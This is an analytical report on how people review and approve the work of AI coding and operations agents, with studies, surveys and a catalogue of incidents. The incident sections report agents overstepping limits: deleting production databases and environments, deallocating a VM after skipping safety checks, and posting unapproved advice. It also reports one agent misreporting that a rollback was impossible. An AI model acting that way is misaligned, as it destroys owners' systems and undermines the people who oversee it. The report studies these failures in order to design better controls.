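*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 500 stars. Developers merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. Engineers at Meta merged only 25.5% of the changes from its test-repair agent, so the rate varies a lot between settings.

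Whether an agent's code is merged may also depend on who uses the agent. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on the outcome, for both human and agent code. A low merge rate might therefore reflect an unfamiliar contributor as much as bad code. This should matter less in incident response, where an on-call engineer usually deals with the same agent every time.

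### How closely people review agents' code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in repositories with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review for 61%. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and by the study's counts a person took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, however, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. But about a third of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent or an automated tool, compared with 6% on human work. A customer who measures review depth by counting messages between approvers and an operations agent should likewise separate questions about the evidence from instructions.

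*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers change with experience. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. In the other reviews, people asked for changes or only left comments, so not all of those reviews were rejections.

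The number of comments reviewers left on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months, which makes a general increase in leniency unlikely. Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same effect after allowing for the size of each change, but it uses the same reviewers' records and so isn't independent confirmation.

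The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers probably spent most of that time on other work.

All of these review and merge studies except Meta's use a dataset called AIDev. OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the pull requests in the part that Duma and colleagues examined (21,799 of 33,596), according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected a different dataset, the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026, and found review becoming more common.

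| | Agents' pull requests, mid-2025 | Agents' pull requests, early 2026 | Human pull requests, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged changes with no human review | Over 50% | About 12% | About 14% |
| Median time to merge | About 20 minutes | 2–3 hours | About 8 hours |

Both trends could be real, because Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged changes received any review, while Yu and colleagues measured how individual reviewers behaved. More changes may now be getting reviewed, with each reviewer looking less closely.

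People also seem to review riskier changes more often. In projects that merged some changes without review, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. If on-call engineers make the same distinction, they will check a database restart more carefully than a request to collect logs.

The person who reviews an agent's code is often the one who asked for it. In an average project, the developer who submitted the pull request was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' changes, compared with 21.5% of human ones. That developer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is only a tool. The same question arises with AWS's agent, where one operator can request a fix and approve it.

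### What surveys of operations staff measure

Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) states that a human verifies 69% of AI agents' decisions. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, commissioned the survey of 919 senior leaders at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The survey ran in November and December 2025 and covered agents in customer service, finance and other fields as well as IT operations.

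Dynatrace's report doesn't give the wording of the question, and it describes the result inconsistently. It gives 69% as a share of decisions in one place, but "more than two-thirds" refers to respondents in another. Only 47% of respondents listed human review among their validation methods. Even if those respondents' companies checked every decision, the overall share of decisions checked could reach 69% only if they made more decisions than the other companies or if Dynatrace also counted other kinds of checks.

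An earlier Dynatrace survey of 842 technology leaders also produced a figure of 69%, but for the share of "AI-powered decisions" that include a human check, according to Greenberg's *Human-in-the-loop Still in 69% of AI Decisions as Adoption Soars*. The two surveys had different respondents and apparently measured different things, so the match doesn't make either figure more reliable.

"Verified" could also mean only that somebody pressed a button. By that standard, the testers verified every dangerous command in Anthropic's test, including the 86% they approved. A senior leader may know that the company requires approval but not what engineers read before giving it.

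Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026) is closer to the subject but doesn't appear to give a verification rate. It draws on another survey of 919 people, from October 2025 to January 2026. Dynatrace reports that half of the site reliability engineers used AI for automated incident response, which could range from sorting alerts to restarting servers.

Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) asked 418 people in reliability roles, "What is your comfort level with AI-generated suggestions during incident response?" Sixty-five percent were somewhat comfortable and 7% very comfortable. The survey ran in July and August 2025, before AWS had previewed its agent, and asked about suggestions, not actions. Catchpoint belongs to LogicMonitor, which sells the Edwin AI agent, so it has an interest in showing that engineers welcome such tools.

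86% of directors were comfortable, compared with only 64% of engineers who manage nobody, which is a reason for caution about Dynatrace's survey of senior leaders. Catchpoint also lists checking AI's actions among the chores that AI creates, but doesn't report how much time engineers spend on it.

Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, surveyed more than 1,300 people in 76 countries from October 2025 to early January 2026 (*Engineers Want AI in Observability*, 2026). Among respondents, 77% saw value in AI taking autonomous actions, and 15% didn't yet trust it to act for them. Ninety-five percent considered it important for AI to show its reasoning, but that figure doesn't show how many of them read the reasoning before approving a fix.

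Survey researchers could measure actual behavior more accurately by asking engineers about the last fix they approved and comparing their answers with the approval log.

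## What failures have been reported, and would an approval have stopped them?

In most of the failures that companies and engineers have described publicly since mid-2025, the agent made the harmful change without asking anyone. An approval step could have stopped some of these. But in the best-documented case where a person agreed to a bad proposal, he couldn't see the problem from what the agent showed him. Only one of the reported cases involves a commercial AI operations agent, and Microsoft disclosed that one itself. Most of the others involve coding agents with access to running systems.

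### A virtual machine and two missing checks

In August 2026, Microsoft wrote that Azure SRE Agent had wrongly deallocated a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing the hardware it runs on. The agent had instructions to deallocate machines only after five safety checks, but the logging service became unavailable after the third. The agent then matched the situation to an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

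Microsoft's approval policy did not cover the action, so nobody had a chance to deny it. Microsoft doesn't give the date, the machine's purpose or the effect on users, so readers can't judge how much harm the mistake did.

Whether an approver would have caught the problem depends on what the request contained. A list of five checks with two marked "not done" would have made it obvious. But if the request had said, truthfully, that deallocation had been safe in a similar case, the same approver might have been persuaded to allow it.

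A scripted runbook would probably have been safer than an approval. If the five checks had been steps in a script, like those in the database runbook, the missing fourth result would have stopped the job without anyone having to be awake.

Microsoft's remedy is a guard that evaluates the operation, the target and the evidence together. Google's *AI in SRE* describes a similar assessment for Google's services, based on current releases, active incidents and the time of day. Taking a group of servers out of use might normally be low-risk but high-risk during a regional peak. Such an assessment would have prevented Microsoft's mistake only if it also treated an unfinished check as a reason to stop.

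The case is also evidence against letting the agent decide when it needs a person, because Azure SRE Agent had a good reason to call someone and didn't. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on leaving that decision to agents, wants them to respond to alerts first and page an engineer only when they can't solve the problem, according to *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026).

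### Kiro and the AWS interruption

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, published in early 2026, describes an incident involving Kiro, a coding agent rather than an incident-response product. Four people familiar with the matter said AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to explore their AWS costs.

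Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted.

The two accounts also differ on approval. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times says whether Kiro showed the engineer a request to delete the environment. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests Kiro didn't show one.

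Both explanations can be right. The access settings explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon says the same issue could occur with a manual action, which is true of the permissions, but an engineer might have looked for a less drastic fix.

Afterward, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds an approval by a second person. A colleague who read "delete and recreate the environment" might well have objected, because the wording makes the danger obvious. Narrower permissions would have been more reliable, because an agent with the read-only access that Somarouthu's team gives its own agent could not delete an environment.

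The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the earlier one didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". In a later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it did not clearly deny that an internal incident took place.

### Coding agents with production access

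In late April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database and the backups stored with it. The company was using Cursor with an Anthropic model. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into mismatched credentials while working in the staging environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, without asking a person first.

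TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and one request to the cloud provider. Nobody could have stepped in during that time. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes a 30-hour crisis in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

An approval request might not have helped much. The agent had wrongly assumed that its action would affect only staging, so its request would probably have described a harmless repair there. To catch the mistake, the approver would have had to find out what else used the volume.

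In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from the production database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). An approver should therefore be cautious about an agent's claims about whether a change can be undone. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and building a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without risking the live system.

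Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who gave a coding agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud. The agent wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge called running such agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid".

### When a person agreed to the change

Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, let Claude Code delete his production database on 26 February 2026. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what happened:

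1. He had moved to a new computer without the state file, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing. Claude started creating them again. Grigorev saw the long list of resources and stopped it.
2. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the original state file from his old computer.
3. Claude unpacked that file into the working folder. The list now contained the production systems, but Grigorev didn't notice.
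4. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That looked logical to him, so he let it run.
5. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. AWS needed 24 hours to restore the database.

Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, as he explains in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Terraform normally asks for confirmation too, but his timeline mentions its auto-approve option, which skips that step. But he read the proposal and agreed with it, so he would probably have approved a prompt showing only the command.

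Terraform's own confirmation would have been more useful, because it would have listed every resource the command would delete, including the production database. Earlier that evening, Grigorev had caught a mistake when he saw about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. An approval request that shows a command's effects therefore gives more protection than one that shows only the command's text.

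In two other cases, a person carried out an AI tool's bad advice. One of these contributed to an outage on Amazon's retail site in March 2026. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have caught the error by checking the wiki page's age, if the tool identified the page.

The other case happened at Meta the same month. According to The Information, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the colleague followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees for more than two hours. Meta said "no user data was mishandled". Azure SRE Agent can also send messages without approval in Review mode, so it could spread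 bad advice in the same way.

### Sorting the cases

The cases fall into three groups according to what the approval step did.

| Group | Case | Did anyone agree to it? | Would an approver have seen the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval required | Kiro | Apparently not | Probably, from the word "delete" |
| No approval required | PocketOS | No | Only by looking up the volume |
| No approval required | Replit | No | Probably, if the request named the production database |
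| No approval required | Yegge | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Approval not triggered | Azure virtual machine | No | Yes, if the request listed the missing checks |
| Approval not triggered | Meta's forum post | Not to the post, but a colleague followed it | Only by testing the advice |
| Approval given wrongly | Grigorev | Yes, informally | Yes, from a list of resources |
| Approval given wrongly | Amazon's retail site | Yes, by following the advice | Perhaps, from the age of the wiki page |

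Some entries are uncertain. If Kiro did ask the engineer before deleting the environment, for example, that case belongs with the wrong approvals.

The number of cases in each group doesn't show how common each kind of failure is. Dramatic deletions attract attention, and an independent developer or the founder of a small company can publish an embarrassing account without asking a legal department.

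### Why an approved bad fix might stay out of sight

No public report appears to describe a person approving a harmful fix from a commercial AI operations agent. Such cases may be rare partly because the products are new. AWS's agent, for example, couldn't make changes in a customer's account until August 2026.

A company might also record the case as human error. AWS's audit log links each action to the operator who approved it, so an investigator may conclude that the operator made a bad change. Grigorev wrote that "this incident was my fault", and Amazon attributed both the Kiro interruption and the retail case to user error. These judgments may be fair, but anyone searching incident reports for AI failures could miss cases recorded as human error.

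Companies also keep many incident reports private, as Amazon did with its report on the Kiro interruption. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from an internal Amazon document before the company's meeting about the retail outages. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, so the deletion may have been a correction. Outsiders learned of the original wording only through a leak.

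In other cases, nobody may notice that the approved fix did harm. If an engineer approves a useless restart during an outage and the real repair comes 20 minutes later, the incident report will probably mention the original fault but not the delay.

The engineer may also find the wrong diagnosis convincing. At the AI company Arthur, an engineer investigated a database problem by pasting query results into Claude. Claude got nearly every step right, but for almost two hours it kept predicting a catastrophic database failure that was never going to happen. If an operations agent had proposed an emergency fix during that time, an approver would have seen mostly sound evidence for it.

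Records may be too poor to settle the question. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that only 26% of 300 enterprise leaders surveyed in February were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. The survey came from Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 49% of organizations can audit every action their agents take. Neither figure is specific to operations agents.

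The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that approvals work. Suppose customers have approved 10,000 fixes and 4% were wrong, the rate for the hurried team in the earlier example. If one in 20 of those 400 wrong fixes did noticeable harm, there would be 20 harmful cases. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of being published by the company, the chance of seeing no public report would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

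### Which controls address which failures

Each product has some protection against all three kinds of failure, but the strength varies.

| Product | No approval required | Approval not triggered | Approval given wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Review mode, if the customer selects it for each response plan | Read-only permissions, so the agent has to ask for credentials | Separate roles for requesting and approving; a ban on deletions |
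| AWS's agent | Approval for every change in an AWS account | No credentials for a change until someone approves it | Credentials for one operation only; fixed refusals, such as deletions |
| Datadog's Bits | Guardrails that require approval | No infrastructure change without a guardrail | Separate approvals for each cluster; a check afterward |
| PagerDuty's Paige | A responder runs the recommended workflow, but the manual doesn't explain the autonomous option | Checks inside the runbook | Checks inside the runbook |

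AWS has the strongest protection against an approval request failing to trigger, because its agent gets credentials to change the customer's account only after someone approves the change. This protection doesn't cover changes in outside services such as GitHub.

The bans on deletion at AWS and Microsoft would also help when an approver agrees too quickly. An agent under either ban should have refused to delete Grigorev's database even after he agreed. But Microsoft's ban wouldn't have prevented Microsoft's own failure, because deallocating a virtual machine isn't deleting it.

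Wrong approvals of ordinary repairs are harder to stop. If an approver accepts a restart of the healthy database copy while the other one is frozen, Azure's role separation and AWS's narrow credentials would both allow it. A runbook would stop the restart if someone had thought to include a check of the other copy first.
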